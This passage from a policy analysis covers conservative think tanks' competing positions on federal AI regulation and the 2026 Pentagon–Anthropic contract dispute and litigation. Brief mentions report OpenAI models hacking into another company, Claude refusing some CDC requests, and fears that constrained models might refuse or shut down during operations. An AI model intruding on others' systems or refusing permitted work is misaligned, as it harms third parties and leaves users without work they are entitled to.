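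Existing law does little about either case. Former officials are permanently barred from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled in office, such as a contract or a lawsuit, but the ban doesn't cover general policies like the action plan. Sacks is still a presidential adviser, so talking to the president is arguably his job. Disclosure might help more than another ban. The White House office that reviews agency regulations publishes a log of its meetings with outsiders about pending rules. No such log exists for executive orders, which is one reason the public knows about the May 21 call only from officials who were angry about it.

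## Conservative think tanks and the division on the right

Think tanks can rarely reach a president directly on the morning of a signing. They work mostly through written comments to agencies, draft bills and open letters, so outsiders can compare what they asked for with what the government did. Conservative think tanks have asked for incompatible things on AI. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts the *War Room* podcast, called the argument "by far the most brutal fight in Washington", as Mitchell reported in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (2026).

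Mitchell sorted the right into four camps: technology accelerationists, populists worried about jobs, pro-family conservatives, and national-security hawks worried about China. Tim Estes, whose company makes AI products for children, told her that the three camps other than the accelerationists make up more than 80% of Trump's base. He gave no data, and he belongs to that group himself. Several think tanks fit partly in two camps.

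### Market-first groups

The Abundance Institute promotes emerging technologies, the R Street Institute promotes free markets and limited government, and Americans for Prosperity is the main campaign group in the network Charles Koch built. All three think existing law deals with most of the harm AI can do. In its March 2025 comment on the planned AI Action Plan, the R Street Institute listed product recalls, laws against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights laws and ordinary lawsuits, and recommended using these before writing new rules. It wanted regulators to look at what an AI system does rather than how a company built it.

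In *Comment on Request for Information* (2025), written for the Abundance Institute, Chilson and Smith put the same idea more strongly. They described AI models as general-purpose software that poses no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies it to a purpose. If so, the law should target the person who misuses a model or the company that builds a product on it, and mostly leave the model's developer alone. But this only works if a court can reach the person who misused the model. A court can usually reach a landlord who screens tenants with a biased program, but usually not a hacker in another country, which was the danger that worried officials about Mythos Preview.

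These groups don't oppose all obligations. Ottero (2025), an analyst at Americans for Prosperity, asked the White House science office for one federal framework that "ensures accountability through transparency". But the groups strongly oppose making developers wait for permission. Loesel argued against this for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026), two weeks before Trump called off the May signing. Loesel wrote that China began making internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. In his account, regulators then started to withhold approval until they liked a model's politics, which turned the registry into a licensing system. He preferred that companies voluntarily give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a few weeks with a model before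 release.

They also disagree with the White House on minor points. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (2026), McGarry welcomed the March 2026 framework on behalf of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance but objected to two parts. He thought parents could not vouch for a child's age without handing over intrusive proof of their own identity, and that grants to help small businesses use AI were a subsidy the technology did not need.

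### The Foundation for American Innovation and state capacity

The Foundation for American Innovation also wants fast development, but several of its scholars expect AI to become dangerous soon and want a government able to notice if it does. They care about state capacity, the government's practical ability to carry out its plans. For frontier AI, that mainly means employing people who can evaluate the models.

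Sam Hammond, the foundation's chief economist, set out this view in *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025). He called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction". He also thought it plausible that extremely powerful autonomous systems would emerge within 18 months, and wrote that his main recommendation had long been basic monitoring of the top laboratories. He thought the companies had been good about reporting incidents voluntarily, but that they should not be allowed to leave things out or report late. The market-first groups would not support such a requirement.

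Eight months later, the foundation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) supported preemption only if Congress also created a national framework. It criticized the White House for proposing no whistleblower protections and no transparency or safety-testing requirements for frontier companies, all of which it described as common in state laws. It also urged Congress to authorize and fund bodies such as CAISI. Dean Ball, another of the foundation's fellows, preferred to keep testing voluntary. The foundation lets its staff disagree in public and generally takes no institutional positions.

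They did favor a legal requirement in one area, the sale of DNA. In spring 2026 Ball, the foundation's president Zach Graves and a colleague led an open letter asking Congress to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and keep records, and the chief executives of major AI laboratories signed it. AI may give more people the knowledge to make a pathogen, but they would still need to order the material, so a rule about orders can work without regulating AI models.

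The America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, shares the interest in government capacity. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, it pointed out that federal salaries top out around $250,000, a fraction of what private companies pay even average AI specialists, and that no statute authorizes CAISI. Its scholars are also closer to the family groups than Hammond is. Writing for the institute, Thayer (2026) argued that companies owe users moral discernment as "an affirmative duty of the builder".

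### Heritage's charter proposal

The Heritage Foundation, the best-known conservative think tank in Washington, praised the AI Action Plan on the day it came out (Heritage Foundation, 2025). But it had no sympathy for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had just voted down. Two weeks later Hodges and Cochrane, in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (2025), wrote that the moratorium had alienated pro-family conservatives and would have blocked "commonsense safeguards" such as rules for mental health chatbots. They proposed an alternative, which would work like this:

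1. Congress authorizes both the federal government and the states to issue "AI charters" to companies that develop or deploy models.
2. A company decides whether to apply for one, and to which government. The charter can cover one product or a whole model.
3. The issuing government sets conditions on transparency, child safety, payment for content, data handling, ideological bias and alignment with users' values.
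4. A company that meets the conditions gets some protection from civil lawsuits. Other states can't impose conflicting or stricter rules on the issues that the charter covers.
5. Minimum federal protections apply everywhere, so that states don't compete by offering ever weaker charters.

A company without a charter would still have to deal with each state's laws. In Hodges and Cochrane's example, xAI could charter its Grok model in Texas, and California could not override the charter's terms.

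They compare this to corporate law, under which a company incorporated in Delaware follows Delaware's rules on its internal affairs wherever it does business. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those rules govern relations among a company's directors and shareholders, who chose to be involved. A Delaware company selling to Californians still has to obey California's consumer protection laws. The AI charter would instead let xAI's choice of Texas determine which legal protections a teenager in Los Angeles has.

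Banking is a closer but less encouraging precedent. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha* that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest its home state allowed. South Dakota and Delaware loosened their limits, and large banks moved their credit card businesses there. The protection AI charters offered would therefore depend almost entirely on the federal minimum, which Hodges and Cochrane did not spell out. If Congress could agree on a good minimum, it would have solved much of the problem that the charters were meant to get around.

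By December 2025 Heritage was emphasizing that Congress should pass federal standards before displacing conflicting state laws. Dorsey did not rule out preemption in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (2025), but argued that until those standards passed, states should keep their laws against chatbots that encourage self-harm or generate sexual content for minors. In June 2026 a longer Heritage paper, *Technology and the Human Person* (2026), warned analysts against proposing "something—anything" in response to worries about AI.

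### Family groups and populists

The family groups' first concern is how AI affects children and households. Michael Toscano, who runs the technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, told Mitchell that family life, not the AI industry, was fragile and needed protection. He wanted a federal working group on technology and the family, and a council through which religious Americans could advise Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An article in The Daily Signal, *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, proposed testing frontier models for flattery and manipulation that could harm children, elderly people or people with mental disabilities. These tests would cover very different dangers from the NSA's classified hacking benchmark.

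Most of these groups distrust preemption, even when the White House promises exceptions. An op-ed the institute carried, *The White House is wrong. Utah voters want safe AI*, accused the administration of breaking a deal. David Sacks had said that the December 2025 order would not be used against child-safety laws, but the White House then told Utah legislators in a one-sentence memo that HB 286, a Republican bill, was "unfixable". Bridges, who edits the Family Research Council's news site, argued that local governments should keep their authority over AI because a technology developing this fast needs more people watching it. American Principles Project, a socially conservative campaign group, had also opposed the 2025 moratorium.

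Bannon's circle is more hostile to AI itself. Bannon has called it "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, and he expects it to take entry-level jobs from people in their twenties. Joe Allen, an author who shares his worries, told Mitchell that states could "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI.

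Many populists would accept a single federal law if it were strict enough. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would create a single set of federal rules, including mandatory bias audits and broad liability for developers. The Article III Project, a populist legal group, endorsed the bill in *A3P Statement on the Introduction of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Market-first groups consider it a disaster. R Street's Adam Thierer, whom McGarry quotes, objected to its "open-ended liability provisions" and said it even raised the possibility of nationalizing AI laboratories.

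| | Preemption | Child safety | Testing before release | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance, R Street, Americans for Prosperity | For, at least temporarily | Existing law; parental controls in the White House framework | Voluntary | On people who misuse or deploy a model, seldom on its developer |
| Foundation for American Innovation | For, if Congress also sets a national standard | National age checks; states keep their general child-protection laws | For a better-funded CAISI; scholars differ on requirements | No common position, though two scholars attacked Blackburn's bill |
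| Heritage | Only after federal standards | A priority; state chatbot laws stay until federal ones replace them | Not among the charter's listed conditions | Companies answer for harms; charter holders get partial protection |
| Family and populist groups | Mostly against, though some back Blackburn's federal rulebook | The family groups' first concern | Mandatory, with government approval, for those who signed the May 2026 letter | Broad liability for developers, for those who back Blackburn's bill |

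### The premises behind the positions

Most of these differences follow from what each group fears most. The market-first groups fear the state, because a government that can block a product can demand favors for letting it through, and the next administration inherits the power. They have applied this argument to Trump as well. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, R Street's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* described the result as closer to a commercial blacklist than a purchasing decision. Ball and Hammond attacked the Pentagon's threats in similar terms in the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI Experts* (2026).

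Populists fear the companies more. Bannon told Mitchell that the White House technology office was "basically captive" to technology billionaires. On that view, voluntary review is nearly worthless because the people who profit from a release still decide whether it goes ahead.

Both sides could cite events from the summer of 2026. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic was the kind of sudden, unexplained use of power that Loesel had warned about a month earlier. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, which weakens the case for leaving safety to the developers. Neither event settles which danger is greater, and a badly designed approval system could produce both if officials protected the companies that pleased them.

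Conservatives on all sides of the debate cite China to support opposing policies. The market-first groups say regulation slows American companies down. Hawks such as Senator Josh Hawley want to keep China from getting American chips and AI technology, while R Street prefers to limit export controls and outcompete China. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Mitchell that the country needed transparency from "big tech elites" but could lose to China if it regulated too much.

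Dorsey's argument about China is the most original. She reasons that Beijing can order people to use AI while Washington has to persuade them, so public trust is a strategic asset, and preemption without standards would waste it. She cites surveys in which 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans think AI products do more good than harm, and in which 81% of respondents would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed it. These figures show that Americans are wary, but not that regulation would make them use AI more, since people often answer surveys one way and behave another. She offers Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, as a warning, but it fits this argument poorly because Americans kept using social media after they came to distrust the companies.

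The family groups also have a more basic disagreement with the accelerationists, which Heritage's Daniel Cochrane told Mitchell is about "what it means to flourish as a human being". Better estimates of compliance costs will not change the mind of someone who thinks a chatbot should not be a child's friend. But such estimates could change Heritage's view of preemption, which depends on what Congress offers in exchange.

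Part of the dispute over liability is about what the White House proposed. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026), Chilson rejected the charge that the framework would give AI companies immunity. He argued that Section 230 limited lawsuits under existing legal theories, whereas the framework would only stop states from creating new duties that make developers liable for what others do. General tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, would survive, in his reading.

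Chilson's distinction is real, but it relies on a generous reading. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would also forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If a criminal used a model to plan an attack and a victim sued the developer for negligence, it is unclear whether damages would count as a penalty. Congress would have to settle that when drafting the law.

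### The coalition letters

On January 28, 2026, representatives of 43 organizations asked Congress for temporary, targeted preemption of state laws while it worked on a national framework. In their letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), published by Americans for Prosperity, they argued that a few states could otherwise set rules for the whole country, and that startups would find it harder than large companies to absorb compliance costs. The signatories included Abundance's Neil Chilson, R Street's Thierer, and representatives of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Goldwater Institute and about a dozen other state think tanks. Nobody signed for Heritage, the Foundation for American Innovation or the Institute for Family Studies.

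A second letter, which Independent Women (2026) published on March 24, urged Congress to adopt the White House framework released four days earlier. Of its 32 signatories, 28 represented groups that had also signed the first letter in January. Those groups had stressed in January that preemption should be temporary, but the framework they endorsed in March sets no time limit.

Counting the signatories overstates the number of independent voices. The LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America, which signed in January, belong to the same Koch network as Americans for Prosperity, and Digital Liberty is a project of Americans for Tax Reform. NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association are trade groups that represent large technology companies.

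The populists replied in May with a letter from Bannon and more than 60 others, organized by a conservative group called Humans First. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published it on May 18, three days before the signing that Trump called off. The signatories asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. They compared such models to nuclear systems and aviation, and attacked "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public.

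The signatories included Toscano; Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who chairs Humans First; Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI; and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. About three dozen signatories were church leaders, WCBM reported in *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

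The signatories wanted Trump to do this by executive order, but the regulators of airliners and reactors get their powers from statutes, and no such statute covers AI models. Axios reported that even White House officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval.

Republican voters seem to support government testing of AI models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll released on May 22, 79% of them wanted such testing, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The institute campaigns for testing, and people tend to like safety tests in the abstract, but the margin is large enough that a different wording would probably still have produced a majority.

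### Who funds whom

US law doesn't require think tanks to name their donors publicly, so the record is incomplete. The Foundation for American Innovation discloses more than most. Its *About* page lists corporate supporters and event sponsors that include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its philanthropic supporters include Stand Together Trust, from the Koch network, and two major funders of AI safety work, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

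The same think tank therefore takes money from companies that want light regulation, investors who campaign for it, and donors who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. The safety money also has ties to the industry, because Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donors behind those two funders, were both early investors in Anthropic. The foundation's list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell which of these groups gives the most.

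Other money is easier to match to a position:

- **For preemption.** In late 2025 Building America's Future, a nonprofit funded by Elon Musk and others, spent a six-figure sum on advertisements urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. Build American AI, which signed both preemption letters, is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz backs.
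- **For child protection.** The Alliance for a Better Future launched on March 23, 2026 with at least $10 million to spend on online protections for children, and had soon held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill, The Daily Signal reported. Its chief executive, Janet Vestal Kelly, called the White House framework "an excellent start".
- **For mandatory testing.** The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the May poll and whose employee signed the letter, owes most of its wealth to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum.

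The Article III Project dismisses its opponents as "Big Tech-funded front groups". That label is roughly fair for a trade association, whose job is to speak for its members, but it poorly explains why Thierer opposes new rules. He published a book-length case for "permissionless innovation" in 2014, long before anyone was lobbying about frontier models. Donors can fund scholars who already agree with them, so they rarely need to change a scholar's mind. Their money probably affects how many such scholars have jobs, and how often Congress hears from them, more than what any one of them thinks.

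### Tracing proposals into policy

A matching proposal is good evidence of influence only if it came first, is specific, and is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. Influence on the AI Action Plan is hard to establish this way. The government received 10,068 responses when it asked for ideas, according to NITRD, the federal office that collected them, so almost anything in the plan will match at least one response. The government had also asked commenters to let it reuse their text without attribution, so a lack of credit does not show that a proposal had no influence.

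The best match is between Chilson and Smith's comment of March 14, 2025 and Trump's order on state laws nine months later. They proposed an "Anti-Patchwork Executive Order" that, among other things, would have told agencies to say when a state would lose federal money, such as BEAD broadband funds, because of its AI rules. They also wanted the attorney general to support private lawsuits against state AI laws. The December order used BEAD money as leverage and created a litigation task force, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a private company's suit against Colorado.

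This is specific and came before the order, but Senator Ted Cruz had also tied BEAD money to state AI laws in June 2025, so the White House could have taken the idea from his bill. Chilson and Smith wanted to argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, a theory Andreessen Horowitz was also promoting, while the department relied on equal protection in Colorado. The order also left out some of their other ideas, such as exempting federal contractors from state AI rules and giving faster permits to projects in AI-friendly states. They may well have contributed to the order, but nobody has shown that the drafters worked from their text.

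Three other resemblances are weaker:

- **The testing center's name.** Chilson and Smith suggested renaming the AI Safety Institute the "AI Standards Institute". Three months later Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But it sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so "standards" was an obvious word for anyone who wanted to drop "safety".
- **The moratorium.** In March 2025 R Street suggested a "learning period moratorium" on new AI rules, and in May the House passed a ten-year moratorium. R Street's version would have restrained federal agencies as well as states, and the House's stopped states from enforcing laws they already had.
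- **Liability.** Chilson and Smith proposed limiting developers' liability for damage that third parties cause with their models. The March 2026 framework has a similar rule for states, but many developers wanted that too.

The Foundation for American Innovation claims considerable influence, in careful wording, in its newsletter to supporters, *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). It says that the June 2026 order "reflects" Ball's case for voluntary testing, that the Colorado lawsuit "follows" his argument, and that CAISI's new testing agreements deliver on what he urged. But Ball himself called the June order a mistake, so it is an odd success to claim. Colorado was the only state named in the December order, so the Justice Department did not need a think tank to identify it. And CAISI had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before it signed the new ones.

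The newsletter's claim about Congress is easier to check because it compares two public texts. It describes the June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as "structured like" Ball's proposal, "Be It Enacted", and notes that the draft's $100 million for CAISI is in line with a colleague's recommendations. Congressional staff do borrow from model bills, but neither sponsor has credited Ball, so the resemblance shows at most that the drafters had probably read his work. Ball's role in writing the AI Action Plan is clearer, but he worked on it as a government employee, before he joined the foundation.

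The foundation may have more influence through the people it trains and connects than through its papers. It runs an eight-week fellowship for conservative policy staff, with 20 fellows in the current round. With two partner organizations, it also runs a network of almost 40 people from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry. The effects of such programs are almost impossible to trace, because former fellows who later write memos won't cite the conversations where they first heard an idea.

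Shared wording can also make opponents appear to agree, for example in an automated search for matching phrases. Sacks promised that federal AI legislation would address four Cs: child safety, communities, creators and censorship. Blackburn said that Trump had asked her to introduce her bill, and advertised it as protecting "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". The slogans are nearly the same, but her bill would expose developers to the lawsuits that the White House framework tries to prevent.

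The family groups and populists have mostly shown that they can block measures. Hodges and Cochrane credit the pro-family right with defeating the 2025 moratorium, and its opposition fairly clearly made the difference, since the provision collapsed within a day once Blackburn abandoned her compromise with Cruz. These groups probably also helped bring about the exceptions for child-safety laws in later White House texts. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told The Daily Signal that the framework was open-ended partly to accommodate what conservative activists had been asking for.

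They have had much less success getting rules adopted. Fifteen days after Axios published the May letter asking for mandatory approval, Trump signed an order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

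## When the government opposes a company's own limits

The populists who wrote to Trump in May 2026 wanted him to impose limits on AI companies. Less than three months earlier, his administration had punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models. The limits barred using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision.

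### The contract and its two limits

Until then Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

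Military users had fewer restrictions than the public and could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. But the usage policy always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model, so it would not have known about a breach unless someone told it.

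In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. For instance, agencies can already buy location data from commercial brokers, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individual people.

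On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from a general policy.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

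The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, as worded, covered even uses of Claude unrelated to military work.

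Afterward, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

Hegseth had made two designations. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that they rest on separate statutes, a 2010 law on the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Different courts hear challenges under each statute.

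### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman said the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. These limits sounded like Anthropic's, and many people wondered why the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for terms it had accepted from OpenAI.

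The parts of the contract that OpenAI published allow use for all lawful purposes and mostly tie the company's restrictions to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, they bar the model from independently directing weapons where law or policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses even if they were legal. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language against surveillance of Americans.

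OpenAI relied more on technical controls, such as running the models in the cloud with its own safety systems. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Anthropic's own limits had no technical enforcement. If OpenAI's controls work as described, it might notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen, but its contract would give it less basis to object to a lawful use. Which arrangement protects people better depends largely on whether current surveillance law is adequate, the point on which Amodei and the Pentagon disagreed.

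### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. One went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the 2018 law sends challenges there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other, which covered Anthropic's remaining claims, went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

Lin ruled first, on March 26, blocking Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted her finding that the stated reasons appeared to be "pretextual" and that the real motive was unlawful retaliation. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal.

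On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, and the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. But the judges had weighed only the harm of waiting for a full hearing, and they sped up the case to keep the wait short.

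Lin issued her final judgment on August 27. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything:

- The government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment.
- It had denied the company due process, because Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the penalties took effect.
- Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires a danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not an open argument about contract terms.
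- Hegseth had skipped required steps. He never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, instead of the intelligence official whom the Pentagon's own rules specify.

She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

The government's technical case had mostly failed by then. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the same worry applies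 to every AI supplier.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to exclude the company after it refused the Pentagon's terms, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

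That warning does not depend on Anthropic having a secret switch, since a model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. Something like this happened in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao had called AI a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But unpredictability is a reason to test any developer's model more. It doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, unless the company's refusal of the terms made it less trustworthy than other developers.

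The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The 2018 law covers a risk from "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The courts also disagreed about First Amendment retaliation, which the difference in statutes does not explain.

| Measure | Legal basis | Latest ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Presidential instruction | Lin, August 27 | Blocked |
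| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None, as government lawyers conceded | Lin, August 27 | Blocked |
| First designation | 2010 law | Lin, August 27 | Struck down |
| Second designation | 2018 law | D.C. Circuit, September 25 | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Under these rulings the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from building it into them. Civilian agencies can still use Claude, and so can defense contractors in work unrelated to those systems.

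Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the two sides had not announced a settlement.

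The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on June 3, according to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. In September Michael wrote on X that the designation still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Other parts of the government treated the company as a partner. In April White House officials discussed working with it on Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic signed the September accord at the White House four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit.

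### Threatening exclusion and compulsion together

On February 24, Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Critics found the threats contradictory because they required him to believe both that Claude endangered military systems and that the military needed it. Lin treated the threat to compel the company as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage.

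The threats are consistent if Hegseth valued the model and objected only to the terms. He might have preferred to have Claude without restrictions but, if he couldn't, wanted it gone so that commanders would not come to depend on a tool they could not fully use. That makes sense as a negotiating position, but it is much harder to reconcile with the claim of sabotage, because a company that the government forces to supply a product has more reason to sabotage it than one that is free to leave.

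Officials' next actions did not suggest much fear either. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to supply it. Lin also cited news reports that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, had started using Mythos that spring.

Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. It is unclear whether the act can also force a company to sell on terms it offers to nobody. If it can, it is a more serious threat to a developer's limits than exclusion, because an excluded company would lose business but keep its restrictions, while compulsion would remove them. Anthropic's two limits were only contractual, so the government would not have needed a retrained model to get around them.

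### The Pentagon's argument

The case for Hegseth's position runs as follows:

1. Elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Commanders can't rely on a tool whose supplier might object during an operation.
4. The Pentagon should therefore keep such a supplier out of its systems, even as a subcontractor.

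Almost nobody disputes the first step. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The second step is more doubtful, because a company that declines to sell for one purpose doesn't stop the military from pursuing that purpose with another product. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and if they all adopted the same limit, they would be setting military policy without having been elected.

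The Pentagon cited two incidents in support of the third step. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, a commander would have good reason to want a different supplier. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic took no action, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

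Thayer (2026) made a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses of an essential tool.

This argument supports replacing Anthropic, and the company had repeatedly offered to help with that. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. The argument may also support excluding Claude from contractors' work on military systems, because a commander who depends on a contractor's software has the same problem as one who uses Claude directly. It doesn't justify Trump's ban at civilian agencies or Hegseth's attempt to cut off Anthropic's private business.

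### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's side also starts from an ordinary principle:

1. A seller may choose its terms, and a buyer that dislikes them may go elsewhere.
2. Anthropic had good reasons for its two limits.
3. The government did much more than go elsewhere.
4. It did so because the company had criticized it in public.
5. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish criticism.

The second step is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer is well placed to know whether its model is reliable enough to choose targets, and it can drop the limit if the technology improves. The surveillance limit rests on a judgment that the law gives Americans too little protection, which is normally for Congress to decide. The charge that unelected executives are making policy therefore has more force here. Still, companies often refuse business on moral grounds, and they don't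 need to be elected to do so.

The courts disagreed about the fourth step. Amodei rejected the Pentagon's terms and criticized them in the same statement, one day before the penalties, so it is hard to tell whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the response. The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. It also pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished.

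Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. Lin also noted that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

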